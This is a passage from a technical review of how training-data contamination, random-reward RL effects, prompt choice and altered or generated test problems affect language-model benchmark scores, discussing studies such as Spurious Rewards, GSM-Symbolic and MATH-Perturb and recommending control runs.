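| MBPP, exact copies | 46.4% | 63.0% | 48.8% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 49.2% |
| MBPP, near-duplicates | 46.4% | 55.1% | 53.6% | HumanEval: 55.3%, 67.0% |
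| ZebraLogic, exact copies | 36.9% | 48.4% | 43.4% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic, paraphrases | 36.9% | 39.2% | 36.2% | ARC-Challenge: 50.1%, 49.3% |

On MuSR, training on near-duplicates raised the score by more than 21 points, and accuracy rose as much on the unseen questions as on the seen ones. An analyst who compared leaked and clean questions would therefore wrongly conclude that the leak had no effect. Dropping the leaked questions would not remove the gain either.

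Training on text that was merely similar to the test questions left MuSR and MBPP scores almost unchanged and lowered the ZebraLogic score to 22.9%. In a shorter run on exact copies of MuSR questions, the model reached 87.1% with worked solutions from Claude Opus 4.5 and 82.5% with those from the weaker GPT-4.1 mini, so some of the gain may come from imitating a strong model's method.

The team then tried a lower level of contamination, based on the rate of MBPP duplicates in Olmo 3's data, which they estimated at 4 in every 10,000 examples for each test question. They replaced 500 of 10,000 ordinary SFT examples with four near-duplicates of each of 125 MuSR questions. The table shows the accuracy of three models on the other 125 questions after ten passes over the data.

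| Model | No duplicates | Near-duplicates | Exact copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 51.0% | 62.4% | 51.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0% | 68.9% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 63.3% | 74.7% | 75.0% |

The agreement between the three models makes the result more credible, but the gain for Olmo 3 is less certain. After five passes, the near-duplicates had given it no advantage on these questions, and the gap that appeared later is partly due to a fall in the clean model's accuracy from 57.4% to 51.0%. The amount of contamination is also realistic only for a benchmark like MBPP, whose basic exercises appear in many places. The researchers found no near-duplicates of MuSR in the data they searched.

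Spiesberger and colleagues call benchmark gains confounded, meaning that they have two causes that are hard to separate. In an earlier version of the paper, they argue that recent gains reflect both real improvement and a growing amount of training data that amounts to extra test questions. They stress that this doesn't make the gains illusory. The growth in such data is still a hypothesis, because they searched the training data of only one model family and did not compare it with older collections.

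### What counts as inflation

Spiesberger and colleagues call generalisation shallow if it extends to other questions in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Their evidence that the gains stop there is weak. Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing would give about 24%, so the test may be too hard to show any improvement. ARC-Challenge consists of science questions, and there is little reason to expect practice with logic puzzles to help with those. HumanEval is much closer to MBPP, and the HumanEval score rose by 11.7 points after training on near-duplicates, about twice the standard error of the difference. The researchers acknowledge these weaknesses and recommend choosing a related benchmark on which the model already scores well above chance.

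The GRPO results raise the same difficulty. If the planted questions taught the model some arithmetic or programming, part of the rise in its score reflects greater ability, not inflation. Kocyigit and Yildirim suspect that the test questions were better training material than the surrounding text, and that their prompt format also helped. Familiarity with the format could raise the score without improving mathematical skill. GSM-Plus is a limited check for real learning, because a model that remembers an original question can more easily answer an altered version of it. The gain on HumanEval is stronger evidence, since its problems are not edited versions of MBPP's.

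Another objection is that practising similar problems is a legitimate way to learn. In 63% of the CodeForces pairs and 43% of the MBPP pairs that Spiesberger and colleagues classified, the two problems had different statements and shared only an algorithm. For example, one MBPP question asks for the largest difference between the number of 0s and 1s in any stretch of a binary string. Its match in the training data is a textbook exercise that asks for the largest sum of consecutive numbers in a list. Counting each 0 as +1 and each 1 as −1 turns the first problem into the second, and a programmer who noticed this would get credit for applying a known method.

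Spiesberger and colleagues accept a broader form of the objection. Developers may want to train models on every common task instead of relying on them to handle unfamiliar ones, and the resulting models can be useful even if their generalisation is mostly shallow. They reply that developers should then say openly that the test is not separate from the training data, and add that doing well on problems close to that data may not be the same as handling new kinds of problem.

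Both positions are reasonable, because people use scores for different purposes. A company that needs short Python functions can still learn something from an MBPP score that practice has raised, since its own tasks resemble the practice material. The same score would mislead someone judging how the model will handle unfamiliar programming problems, or comparing it with a model that has had less practice. Few users need a model to solve murder mysteries, so a 21-point rise on MuSR matters little unless the skill carries over to other kinds of reasoning.

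## Using control rewards to find what caused a gain

When a score rises after RLVR, the model may have learned from the reward, but it may also have picked up the answer format, used an old habit more often or recalled leaked answers more reliably. To help tell these causes apart, the developer does a control run, which repeats the training with the same model, problems, settings and test, but uses a reward that carries no information about correctness. Any gain in the control run must come from something other than information about which answers are correct.

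A random reward gives each rollout a 1 or 0 by coin toss. A format-only reward gives a 1 to every response with a boxed answer, whether the answer is right or wrong. The gain from training with it shows how much the model improves by learning to present its answers.

### Gains from random rewards

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO for 300 steps on the DeepScaleR problems, changing only the reward between runs. Before this training, the model scored 49.4% on MATH-500.

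| Reward | Which responses earn 1 | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| True answers | Those that match the correct answer | 29.1 points |
| Majority vote | Those that match the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 points |
| Wrong labels | Those that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 points |
| Random | Half of all responses, by coin toss | 21.4 points |
| Format | Those with a boxed answer | 13.8 points |

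Rewarding correct answers therefore added only 7.7 points to the gain from random rewards. The random gain can't be due to the model's responses being mostly right, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, and the penalised responses are just as likely to be right as the rewarded ones. Changing the probability of a reward made little difference to the final score. Even when only one response in a thousand received a reward, accuracy eventually rose by 15 to 20 points. Each batch had 64 problems with 16 rollouts each, so only about one group per batch contained a reward, and the other groups did not change the policy. When no response received a reward, the model did not change.

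Results differed for other models. OLMo 2 7B improved clearly only with true answers, and the Llama models mostly stayed flat or got worse with random rewards. Alibaba's general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B improved with every reward except the random one. Shao and colleagues also reran two published methods, TTRL's majority voting and training on a single problem. Both worked on Qwen models but, with few exceptions, did not help the others. A researcher who tested either method only on Qwen could easily have concluded that it improves models in general.

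The gains also depended on the age of the test. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with true answers and 10.2 with random rewards. On AIME 2025, which took place after all the models were released, true answers had a clear advantage, while the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

### Reasoning in code

Shao and colleagues suggest that the training strengthened habits that the model already had. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in 65.0% of its MATH-500 responses, although it couldn't run the code. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), it wrote a short program and then generated the program's output itself, correctly, as "10.816653826391969". It then gave the exact answer, 3√13. Its accuracy was 60.9% when it used code and 28.0% when it didn't.

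Training on random rewards raised the share of responses with code to 95.6%. If accuracy had stayed at 60.9% with code and 28.0% without it, this shift would have raised the score to 0.956 × 60.9 + 0.044 × 28.0 = 59.5%, a gain of about 10 points. More frequent use of code could account for roughly half of the 21.4-point gain, assuming that code works as well on the problems where the model had not been using it. With rewards based on true answers, the share of code also rose at first but later fell, as the model became more accurate in ordinary language.

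To test whether code causes the higher accuracy, Shao and colleagues made the untrained models begin every response with "Let's solve this using Python." Accuracy rose from 49.4% to 64.4% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B but fell from 36.8% to 15.2% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Rewarding any response that contained the word "python" had a similar effect, again with gains mainly in the Qwen2.5-Math models.

The habit of writing code also helps to explain why other models did not benefit. The SFT version of OLMo 2 7B used code in 98.0% of its responses, but only 21.0% of those were correct, compared with 40.0% of its responses without code. The plain format reward made this model worse, but it gained 8.9 points when the team rewarded a boxed answer only if the response contained no code.

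Code explains only part of the gains. The same ban on code removed Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain from the format reward but did not change its gain on MATH-500 from wrong labels. The Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves, and a reward for avoiding repetition also raised their scores.

### How clipping could favour likely tokens

A coin toss doesn't favour code over ordinary language, so something else in the training would have to. Shao and colleagues propose ratio clipping. Let r be a token's current probability divided by its probability when the policy generated the rollouts, and let ε be the width of the band on either side of 1. With random rewards, the average push on the token's probability is proportional to

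+μ if r < 1 − ε

0 if 1 − ε ≤ r ≤ 1 + ε

−μ if r > 1 + ε

Here μ is positive and equals half the average size of the advantages. Inside the band, the upward and downward pushes cancel on average. Clipping tends to return a token to its band, because it removes upward pushes above the band and downward pushes below it.

With ε = 0.2, a token that starts at a probability of 0.85 has a band from 0.68 to 1.02. A probability can't exceed 1, so this token never gets the downward push, but it does get an upward push if it falls below 0.68. No token that starts above 1/1.2 ≈ 0.833 can get the downward push. A token that starts at 0.5 has a band from 0.40 to 0.60 and can leave it on either side. Over many updates, this asymmetry could make the model do more of what it usually does.

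The effect is weaker than it may sound, because the token that started at 0.85 gets an upward push on average only after its probability has fallen below 0.68. While it stays between 0.68 and 1, its average push is zero, the same as for a token at 0.5 that stays within its own band.

To test the idea, Shao and colleagues removed clipping from the code and, in separate runs, changed the batch sizes so that the policy made only one update per set of rollouts, which keeps r at 1. The model did not improve on average under any of these changes, while it consistently improved with clipping. But the runs with altered batch sizes made only an eighth as many updates, and some of the runs with clipping removed from the code reached high scores by chance. Shao and colleagues first offered clipping as a conjecture. In their February 2026 revision, they present it as the explanation and add that large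 gains from random rewards on Qwen models need not "reflect genuine capability improvements".

### Memorised answers and RandomCalculation

Wu and colleagues, whose audit found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete more than half of the MATH-500 questions from a partial prompt, agree that clipping favours likely tokens. But they argue that on MATH-500 those tokens belong to memorised answers, so random rewards help the model to recall what it has already seen.

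Their test of this idea needed problems that could not have leaked. They wrote a generator, RandomCalculation, that combines whole numbers from 0 to 100, and fractions, squares and cubes made from them, using addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. It produced 1,000 problems for each length from 1 to 20 steps. One of the five-step problems is

45² − (94/6) / ((76/4) / (19/5) − 35³) + 81²

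and its answer is 8586.00036544592. A model would rarely match such a long decimal exactly, so a binary reward would almost always be 0. Wu and colleagues therefore used a continuous one:

reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / (|b| + c), 1)

Here a is the model's answer, b is the correct one, and c is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The formula deducts up to half a point each for absolute and relative error. For the problem above, an answer of 8586.5 earns 0.75, 8600 earns 0.499 and 8000 earns 0.466. An answer of 8586, which you get by ignoring the complicated middle term, earns 0.9998.

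The team trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 of the five-step problems and kept the other 300 for validation, then did the same with the ten-step problems. As a demanding baseline, they took the best of 16 responses from the untrained model.

- With the correct reward, the validation reward rose steadily and passed the best-of-16 baseline.
- With random rewards or wrong labels, training was unstable and brought small gains at best. These shrank further on the ten-step problems. Wu and colleagues attribute them to learning the answer format.
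- With an inverted reward, which pays only for wrong answers, performance quickly collapsed.

Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did not beat its own best-of-16 baseline even with the correct reward. Wu and colleagues conclude that Qwen is better at mathematics, but that this doesn't explain its gains on MATH-500 from random rewards, since those gains disappear on new problems.

### Does new arithmetic isolate contamination?

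RandomCalculation shows that random rewards don't improve Qwen at everything. It is much weaker evidence that leaked questions caused the gains on MATH-500, because the two experiments differ in several other ways:

- MATH-500 requires the model to find a method, while RandomCalculation states the calculation and requires the model to carry it out precisely.
- The model was much less sure of its answers to the ten-step problems, with a typical token probability of about 0.5. By the clipping argument, random rewards should do little there whether or not anything has leaked.
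- The MATH-500 experiment used a binary reward and measured accuracy. RandomCalculation used a continuous reward for both training and validation, and any answer of roughly the right size earns almost half a point.
- The MATH-500 model trained on a large, varied set of competition problems, and the other on 700 problems of a single type.

A habit such as writing code could also produce the whole pattern. Writing code may help the model set up a geometry problem, but if the model can't run the code, it still has to do ten steps of arithmetic itself.

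Wu and colleagues also compared each model's responses before and after training, measuring text overlap on a scale from 0 to 1. After training on random rewards, the overlap was 0.60 on MATH-500 and 0.25 on both sets of RandomCalculation problems. They interpret the high overlap on MATH-500 as a sign of recall. But two attempts at a long calculation will share little text once a single digit differs, so one would expect lower overlap on RandomCalculation even without recall on MATH-500. With correct rewards, the overlap on MATH-500 was 0.56, slightly lower than with random rewards.

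*Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) looks inside the model and identifies particular layers that, in its account, switch Qwen from reasoning to recall. It treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. But a model can also improve on a question because it began to use code, boxed its answer or was lucky, so this choice of questions partly assumes the paper's conclusion.

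The two years of AIME make a better comparison because the problem type, reward and trained models are the same, although the difficulty may differ a little. The random-reward gain of 10.2 points on the older test mostly disappeared on the newer one, as one would expect if leaked questions had contributed to it. But 10.2 points is only about three problems, so chance could explain much of the difference.

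A more direct experiment would be to add test questions to the training data of one of two otherwise identical models, then train both with random rewards. If only the contaminated model improved, contamination would be the cause of the gain.

### Gains without clipping

In *Exploration vs Exploitation* (December 2025), Chen and colleagues dispute both explanations. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on random rewards with Shao and colleagues' settings, several times with clipping and several times without. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens at any point in training, so it could do little to change what the model learned.

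They also calculate that, with these settings, the unclipped part of the update is at least 17 times as large as the correction that clipping makes. The runs that improved without clipping are better evidence, because this calculation compares only average sizes. With random rewards, the unclipped part points in a different direction each time and averages out to zero, but a small correction that always points the same way can add up over thousands of updates.

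According to Chen and colleagues, clipping makes the policy more certain. The policy's entropy fell during training with clipping and rose without it, and accuracy could improve in either case. Greater certainty helps only if the model's preferred answers are mostly right. When they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on past AIME problems, which are much harder for it, its accuracy fluctuated without clearly improving.

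Contamination isn't necessary either, in their view, because other models also gained. Without clipping, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions, rose from 65.6% to 76.6% on MATH-500 within 100 steps, but training broke down at around step 150. With clipping, it made comparable gains. QwQ-32B improved when trained on past AIME problems. The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which may also have seen MATH-500, did not gain similarly.

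These models are poor evidence against contamination. The paper notes that the distilled Llama's base model and its teacher both show signs of contamination on MATH-500, and QwQ-32B comes from the same Qwen team as Qwen2.5. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's failure does show that possible exposure to the test isn't enough to produce a large gain. Chen and colleagues also let the distilled Llama write up to 8,192 tokens, so part of its improvement could come from finishing more responses within the limit.

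#### Why stronger models might benefit more

Chen and colleagues propose that random rewards do less damage to a model that is usually right. Suppose n of the G rollouts for a problem are correct. With a perfect verifier, the correct rollouts' rewards would exceed the group mean by a total of n(G − n)/G. With random rewards, this total averages zero, so the average loss is n(G − n)/G. For 16 rollouts, that is 4 if eight are correct and 1.75 if 14 are correct.

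This fits the observation that training is steadier when accuracy is high. It doesn't explain why accuracy would rise, because correct rollouts have no average advantage once the expected loss is subtracted. The formula is also symmetric, so the loss is still 1.75 when only two rollouts are correct. Chen and colleagues add that for stronger models, more of the damage comes from failing to reward correct answers and less from rewarding wrong ones, but this still gives correct answers no average advantage.

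*Mirage or Method?* likewise links such effects to how well the base model can already do the task, measured by pass@k. This fits Qwen's strong results on MATH-500, but real skill and leaked answers both raise pass@k, so a high pass@k isn't evidence for one over the other.

#### Algorithms that stay flat

Oertell, Zhan and colleagues attribute the effect of random rewards to GRPO itself. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the MATH dataset with four algorithms. Two of these, RLOO and REBEL, don't use clipping or divide by the standard deviation. Both raised accuracy with true rewards and left it unchanged with random ones. With random rewards, GRPO and PPO, an older algorithm that also uses clipping, changed accuracy considerably in either direction. GRPO raised it with one random seed and lowered it with another.

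They then ran an experiment without language, using a game with two equally good options. GRPO drifted towards the option the policy already preferred, while a simple algorithm without these devices did not. This supports Shao and colleagues' idea that GRPO favours existing behaviour, though it doesn't show how large the effect is in a language model.

All three groups saw individual runs improve with random rewards, but they disagree about whether clipped runs improve consistently and whether unclipped runs improve only by chance. A few runs per setting can't settle either question when results vary so much between seeds. Either way, developers face the same risk, since a model can gain many points in a single GRPO run without learning anything from the reward.

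### The low starting score

Chen and colleagues also associate Oertell and colleagues with the view that the gains are artefacts of evaluation. That argument comes mainly from Chandak and colleagues, who point out the low starting scores and argue that better prompts, sampling settings and answer extraction could produce the same improvement without training.

In Shao and colleagues' experiments, the untrained model scored 49.4% with Qwen's default prompt, which asks it to reason step by step and box its answer. When they replaced this prompt with meaningless Latin placeholder text, the untrained model scored 68.8%. This 19.4-point increase is almost as large as the gain from random rewards. The share of responses with a readable answer rose only from 78.9% to 84.1%, so better formatting can account for at most about five of those points.

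Removing the chat template also helps identify the cause of a gain. Wu and colleagues found that the official template substantially lowered the untrained model's accuracy on MATH-500. When they repeated the random-reward training, it mostly raised the model's accuracy to the level the untrained model had reached without the template. Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already trained to use the template, gained very little.

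The gain therefore most likely came from performance that Qwen2.5-Math-7B was already capable of but that the prompt was suppressing. This is compatible with the other explanations. Leaked questions may partly explain why the model can reach 70%, it may reach that score by using code, and clipping or chance may move it in that direction. Training with true answers took the model to 78.5%, above any untrained score reported here, so the correct reward probably contributed something more.

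### Random rewards as a probe of ability

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, use the gains from random rewards to measure what a model already knows. Researchers often test this by training the model, or a small classifier attached to it, on labelled examples, but either may then do well because it learned the task from the labels. Random rewards carry no information about which answers are correct, so any improvement has to come from what the model already knows and from the wording of the problems.

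They applied this test to versions of OLMo 2 7B saved at different points in its development, using newly generated word problems in the style of GSM8K. They trained each version for 500 steps with either true or random rewards. After 34 billion tokens of pre-training, neither reward helped. Near the end of pre-training, at 3,896 billion tokens, accuracy started at 2.5%. True rewards raised it by an average of 79.5 points, and random rewards raised it by 4.3. After another 5 billion tokens of mid-training, accuracy started at 13.5%, and random rewards raised it by 26.8 points.

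The eight runs behind that last average varied widely. Four of them ended between 59.0% and 77.5% and produced most of the gain. The average change with random rewards also varied across 12 versions saved during mid-training, from −11.8 to +26.8 points, and exceeded 10 points for only three.

To separate the effect of the model from the effect of its responses, Mao and colleagues saved responses from two versions of OLMo 2, one from the end of pre-training and one from 5 billion tokens into mid-training. They then trained both versions on each set of responses with identical random rewards, repeating each combination 16 times.

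| Source of the responses | Version trained | Accuracy before | Average gain | Best final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 0.6 points | 9.5% |
| End of pre-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 4.5 points | 80.0% |
| Mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5% | 2.9 points | 14.0% |
| Mid-training | Mid-training | 13.5% | 13.7 points | 57.0% |

The mid-training version gained more from both sets. Chen and colleagues' account can't explain this, because the two versions trained on the same responses and rewards. The result must depend on something in the model being trained.

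Another experiment replaced the text of the training problems with random tokens. One mid-training version started at 20.5% on real problems and reached up to 68.5% when the training prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning. Without the instruction, its score never rose above 23%. Neither prompt contained a problem to solve, so the instruction alone must have prompted a way of responding that training could strengthen.

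The generated problems rule out verbatim leaks, but OLMo 2's mid-training data was chosen partly for particular tasks and may have contained very similar problems. The best-run figures should also be read with caution, because picking the best of 16 or 32 runs requires the correct answers, which the method is meant to exclude. Mao and colleagues define their measure by the average gain, and the average gains are much smaller than the best-run gains. They also acknowledge that the model may only have learned to produce its answers more reliably, and suggest measuring pass@k to find out.

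### The minimum controls

A paper that credits a new reward or training method with better reasoning should include at least these controls:

- **Two model families with different pre-training data.** Qwen2.5 and QwQ would not count as two.
- **A random reward and a format-only reward**, with the same problems, prompt, number of steps and rule for choosing the final version of the model. Each needs several seeds, and the paper should report the average.
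- **A test newer than the models**, alongside the usual benchmarks.

Shao and colleagues recommend training several models with both control rewards, and Wu and colleagues recommend using uncontaminated tests. The developer also needs a fair starting score for the untrained model, and can get one by trying a few simple prompts as well as no prompt.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| True rewards beat both controls on the new test, in both families | The models learned from the reward |
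| The format reward does as well as the true one | The model mainly learned to present its answers |
| Random rewards help only one family | Training brought out habits or memorised answers specific to that family |
| Every reward helps on the old test, but only the true one helps on the new test | Leaked questions may have raised the score on the old test |

Each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about 24 hours on eight A100 processors. Testing two models with three rewards and three seeds would take 18 runs, or 18 days on one such machine. That is practical for a 7-billion-parameter model but not for one many times larger. A developer could run the controls on a smaller model from the same family, but if that model didn't improve, it would be only weak evidence that the larger one wouldn't either. Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B responded to random rewards more slowly than the 7-billion-parameter version,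 and in Chen and colleagues' runs it didn't achieve similar gains.

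## Testing on generated and altered problems

To check whether a benchmark score depends on memorised questions, researchers often repeat the test with questions that were not in any model's training data. Altering existing questions, or generating new ones with a program as Wu and colleagues did with RandomCalculation, is quicker than waiting for new competitions to supply them. A lower score on the new questions can mean that the model memorised the old ones, but it can also mean that the new questions are harder or faulty, or that the first score was high by chance.

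### Three ways to change one problem

One example is the baker question from the discussion of n-gram filters: "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning and twice as many in the afternoon. How many loaves does she sell that day?" The answer is 36.

The easiest change is to turn the question into a template in which the baker sells x loaves in the morning and k times as many in the afternoon. The answer is x(1 + k), so x = 17 and k = 3 give 68. The template's author chooses a range for each variable and adds conditions where necessary, for example that a division must give a whole number. A model will now fail if it memorised only the number 36, but not if it memorised the steps.

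A small edit can also make those steps wrong, as in "A baker sells 12 loaves in the morning, twice as many as in the afternoon." She now sells 6 in the afternoon and 18 in all. Most of the words are the same, but a model that repeats the old solution will answer 36, so that mistake is more informative than a random one.

Finally, a program can write the whole question. It picks a starting number, applies a series of changes, and works out the answer as it goes. For example, the baker might sell 12 loaves in the first hour, twice as many in the second, five fewer than that in the third, and three times the third hour's sales in the fourth, for a total of 12 + 24 + 19 + 57 = 112. Adding hours makes the question harder. *RLVE* (2025) defines such a task by its text template, problem generator and verifier, and uses a whole number to set the difficulty. In its sorting task, a higher number means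 a longer list.

### GSM-Symbolic and the size of the drop

The best-known templated test is *GSM-Symbolic* (2024). Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues made templates from 100 GSM8K test questions and drew 50 variants of each, with new names and numbers. They read ten variants per template by hand and rechecked any question that fewer than two models got right. A second version, GSM-NoOp, added a statement that was meant to sound relevant but not affect the answer. The table shows the accuracy of five of the 25 models they tested.

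| Model | 100 original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 88.0% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned | 74.0% | 74.6% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing the numbers in GSM8K questions lowered models' accuracy more than changing the names. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some of the questions had leaked into training data, and more broadly that language models imitate reasoning steps from that data instead of reasoning.

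The drops in the middle column are small for a comparison that rests on 100 original questions. At 85% accuracy, the 95% interval for a score on 100 questions is ±7 points. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested each model separately and found significant differences for 4 of the 25 models, of which three did worse on the variants and one did better. Mirzadeh and colleagues had found significant drops for nearly all the models because their test treated the score on the 100 originals as exact. They accept that their results are not significant under the blog post's assumptions.

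Two of the four significant differences also look doubtful because the results table seems to contain a copying error. The base models Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B have exactly the same GSM-Symbolic averages and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions, although the base and tuned versions score very differently on the original questions.

Larger numbers explain part of the drop. In the paper's example template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, while the original question had 62. ICLR Blogposts measured two models' error rates in addition and applied them to this template. Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges and 86.6% with ranges close to the original values. That 4.5-point difference is close to the model's overall drop of 5.9 points. For Llama 3 8B, the difference was only 0.8 points.

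Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, checked this across the whole benchmark. They reran 20 of the open models and allowed for the fact that some templates are harder than others. Eight models showed a significant difference between originals and variants, where chance alone would produce about one. They then measured the size of the numbers in each question as

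γ = Σ log₁₀(n)

where the sum runs over the whole numbers written as digits. The baker question has γ = 1.08, and with 240 loaves in place of 12 it would have γ = 2.38. Once the analysis included γ, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models. When the models wrote Python code and an interpreter did the arithmetic, γ had no significant effect.

An effect that is no longer significant may still exist, especially since γ and the choice of variant are correlated. For two models, Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B, Długosz and colleagues found no explanation except patterns learned in training. Some memorisation is therefore plausible, but it is much less general than the original paper implied. All the models they retested came from the original list and had fewer than 30 billion parameters, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. MGSM-Pro, which applies the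 same method in nine languages, still found large drops in performance when the numbers were changed in many languages that have little training data, according to an abstract on Mila's *Kosei Uemura* page.

### Irrelevant statements and faulty variants

The drops in accuracy on GSM-NoOp are far too large to be due to chance. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct answer is 190, but OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five smaller kiwis and answered 185.

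*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), a post on the LessWrong forum, examines whether such statements are really irrelevant. Because GSM-NoOp was not public, its author used Claude Opus 4.6 to add a distracting statement to each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions. GPT-5.5 judged the added statement truly irrelevant in only 117 of the 945 usable questions. In one rejected statement, officials later changed three of a player's baskets from three-pointers to two-pointers, which could well change the total. On the unfiltered questions, accuracy fell about as much as in the original paper. On the 117, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 lost between 0 and 2 points, which could be due to chance.

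The post presents this as a sign that the 2024 findings no longer describe the best models. But GPT-4o, one of the 2024 models, also showed no clear drop on the filtered questions, so the faulty statements explain the result better than progress since then does. The filter may also remove the questions that would reveal the models' weakness, because a statement that misleads language models may also mislead the model that checks it. The two models used as checkers often disagreed, and one kept 36% of the questions while the other kept 12%. A panel of people would be better at judging which statements are irrelevant.

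*GSM-Plus* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2024) altered every GSM8K test question in eight ways, including changing the numbers, reversing the question, rewording it, adding a distracting statement and removing necessary information. GPT-4 drafted the variants, and human annotators corrected 18.85% of them. Human solvers scored 96.8% on the original questions and 98.8% on the variants, while GPT-4 fell from 93.3% to 85.6% and Llama 2 70B from 56.7% to 40.0%.

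The human scores make it unlikely that faulty questions caused the drop. They are weaker evidence that the variants are equally hard for a model, since a careful person can multiply 1,600 by 2 as reliably as 16 by 2. The solvers had also passed the annotators' qualifying exam, so they may have known to watch for missing information. The correct response to missing information is to point it out, which GSM8K never requires, so part of the drop reflects the lack of that skill rather than memorised questions. Models did fairly well with new numbers and rewording, and worst when information was missing, the operations changed or a distracting statement appeared.

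### Competition problems that need a new method

By 2025 the best models solved more than 90% of the MATH benchmark, and researchers turned to harder problems. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest MATH problems and had twelve doctoral students rewrite each one twice with as few edits as possible. The original method solves only one of the two versions. Both versions have new answers, and a second annotator checked each one.

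| Model | Original | Same method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 58.8% | 51.6% | 27.2% |

The "same method" column is the better test for memorised questions, and the problems from MATH's test set serve as a control. Of the 279 problems, 164 come from MATH's official training set and 115 from its test set. MetaMath-13B, fine-tuned on data derived from the training set, solved 53 of the 164 training problems but only 12 of their altered versions. On the test problems, it solved 6 originals and 9 altered versions. Since the alterations did not make the test problems harder, they can't have made the training problems that much harder, so memorisation is much the best explanation for the drop. o1-mini shows no sign of memorisation in the same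 comparison, scoring 93.9% on the original training problems and 93.3% on the altered ones.

The drops in the last column are harder to interpret because the annotators deliberately made those problems more difficult, so Huang and colleagues examined the models' wrong answers. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten at a round table sit next to one another, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in order, and the problem asks for the probability that the first sits next to the second and the second next to the third, which is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes reduced this to the original problem and answered 1/12. From a sample of 20 errors, the team estimated that memorised methods caused 40% of o1-mini's mistakes and 25% of Claude's. With a sample that small, the true figure for o1-mini could plausibly be anywhere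 from about 20% to 65%.

*MatheMagic* (2025) makes the same diagnosis part of its scoring. It changes the rules of arithmetic, shows the model examples of the new rules, and counts how often the model's answer would have been right under the normal rules. Models gave the answer that normal arithmetic would give more often than chance would explain.

Newer models are less sensitive to changes in wording. In *MathRobust-LV* (2025), which rewords competition problems, GPT-5 fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, while the smallest model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, fell from 58.4% to 48.9%. Rewording a problem doesn't change the method needed to solve it, so GPT-5's result doesn't show how it would do on problems altered to require a different method.

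### Reasoning Gym and adjustable difficulty

Unlike altered questions, which stay close to an existing test, generated problems don't need one. Generators also let researchers plot accuracy against difficulty instead of reporting a single score. *REASONING GYM* (Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues, 2025) provides more than 100 generators with matching verifiers, for tasks that include algebra, graph problems, logic puzzles and games. Some settings, such as the number of points in a graph, control difficulty. Others change the structure of the problem, or only its presentation.

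On the hard settings, o3-mini scored 63.5% and DeepSeek-R1 59.5%, compared with 41.5% for Llama 4 Maverick, which was not trained specifically for reasoning. From the easy to the hard settings, o3-mini's score fell by 71.9 points on code tasks and 33.8 on graph tasks. Stojanovski and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned solution templates that stop working on harder problems.

Accuracy can fall steeply on longer problems without memorisation being the cause, because a longer problem has more places to go wrong. *CogniLoad* (2025) generates logic puzzles of adjustable length. DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of those of length 20, 56% at length 100 and 27% at length 250. If the chance of a slip per unit of length had stayed the same as at length 20, accuracy would have been 86% at length 100 and 68% at length 250. Accuracy fell much further, so the model also became less reliable at each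 step. It may have been losing track of a growing number of facts, which is a real weakness but not memorisation.

Generated problems can test for memorisation only if they are as hard as the originals. *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning* (2024) uses knights-and-knaves puzzles, in which each person either always tells the truth or always lies. Its program changes one person's statement, or one part of it, and keeps the new puzzle only if it has a single solution that differs from the old one. The new puzzle looks almost the same as the original and is roughly as hard.

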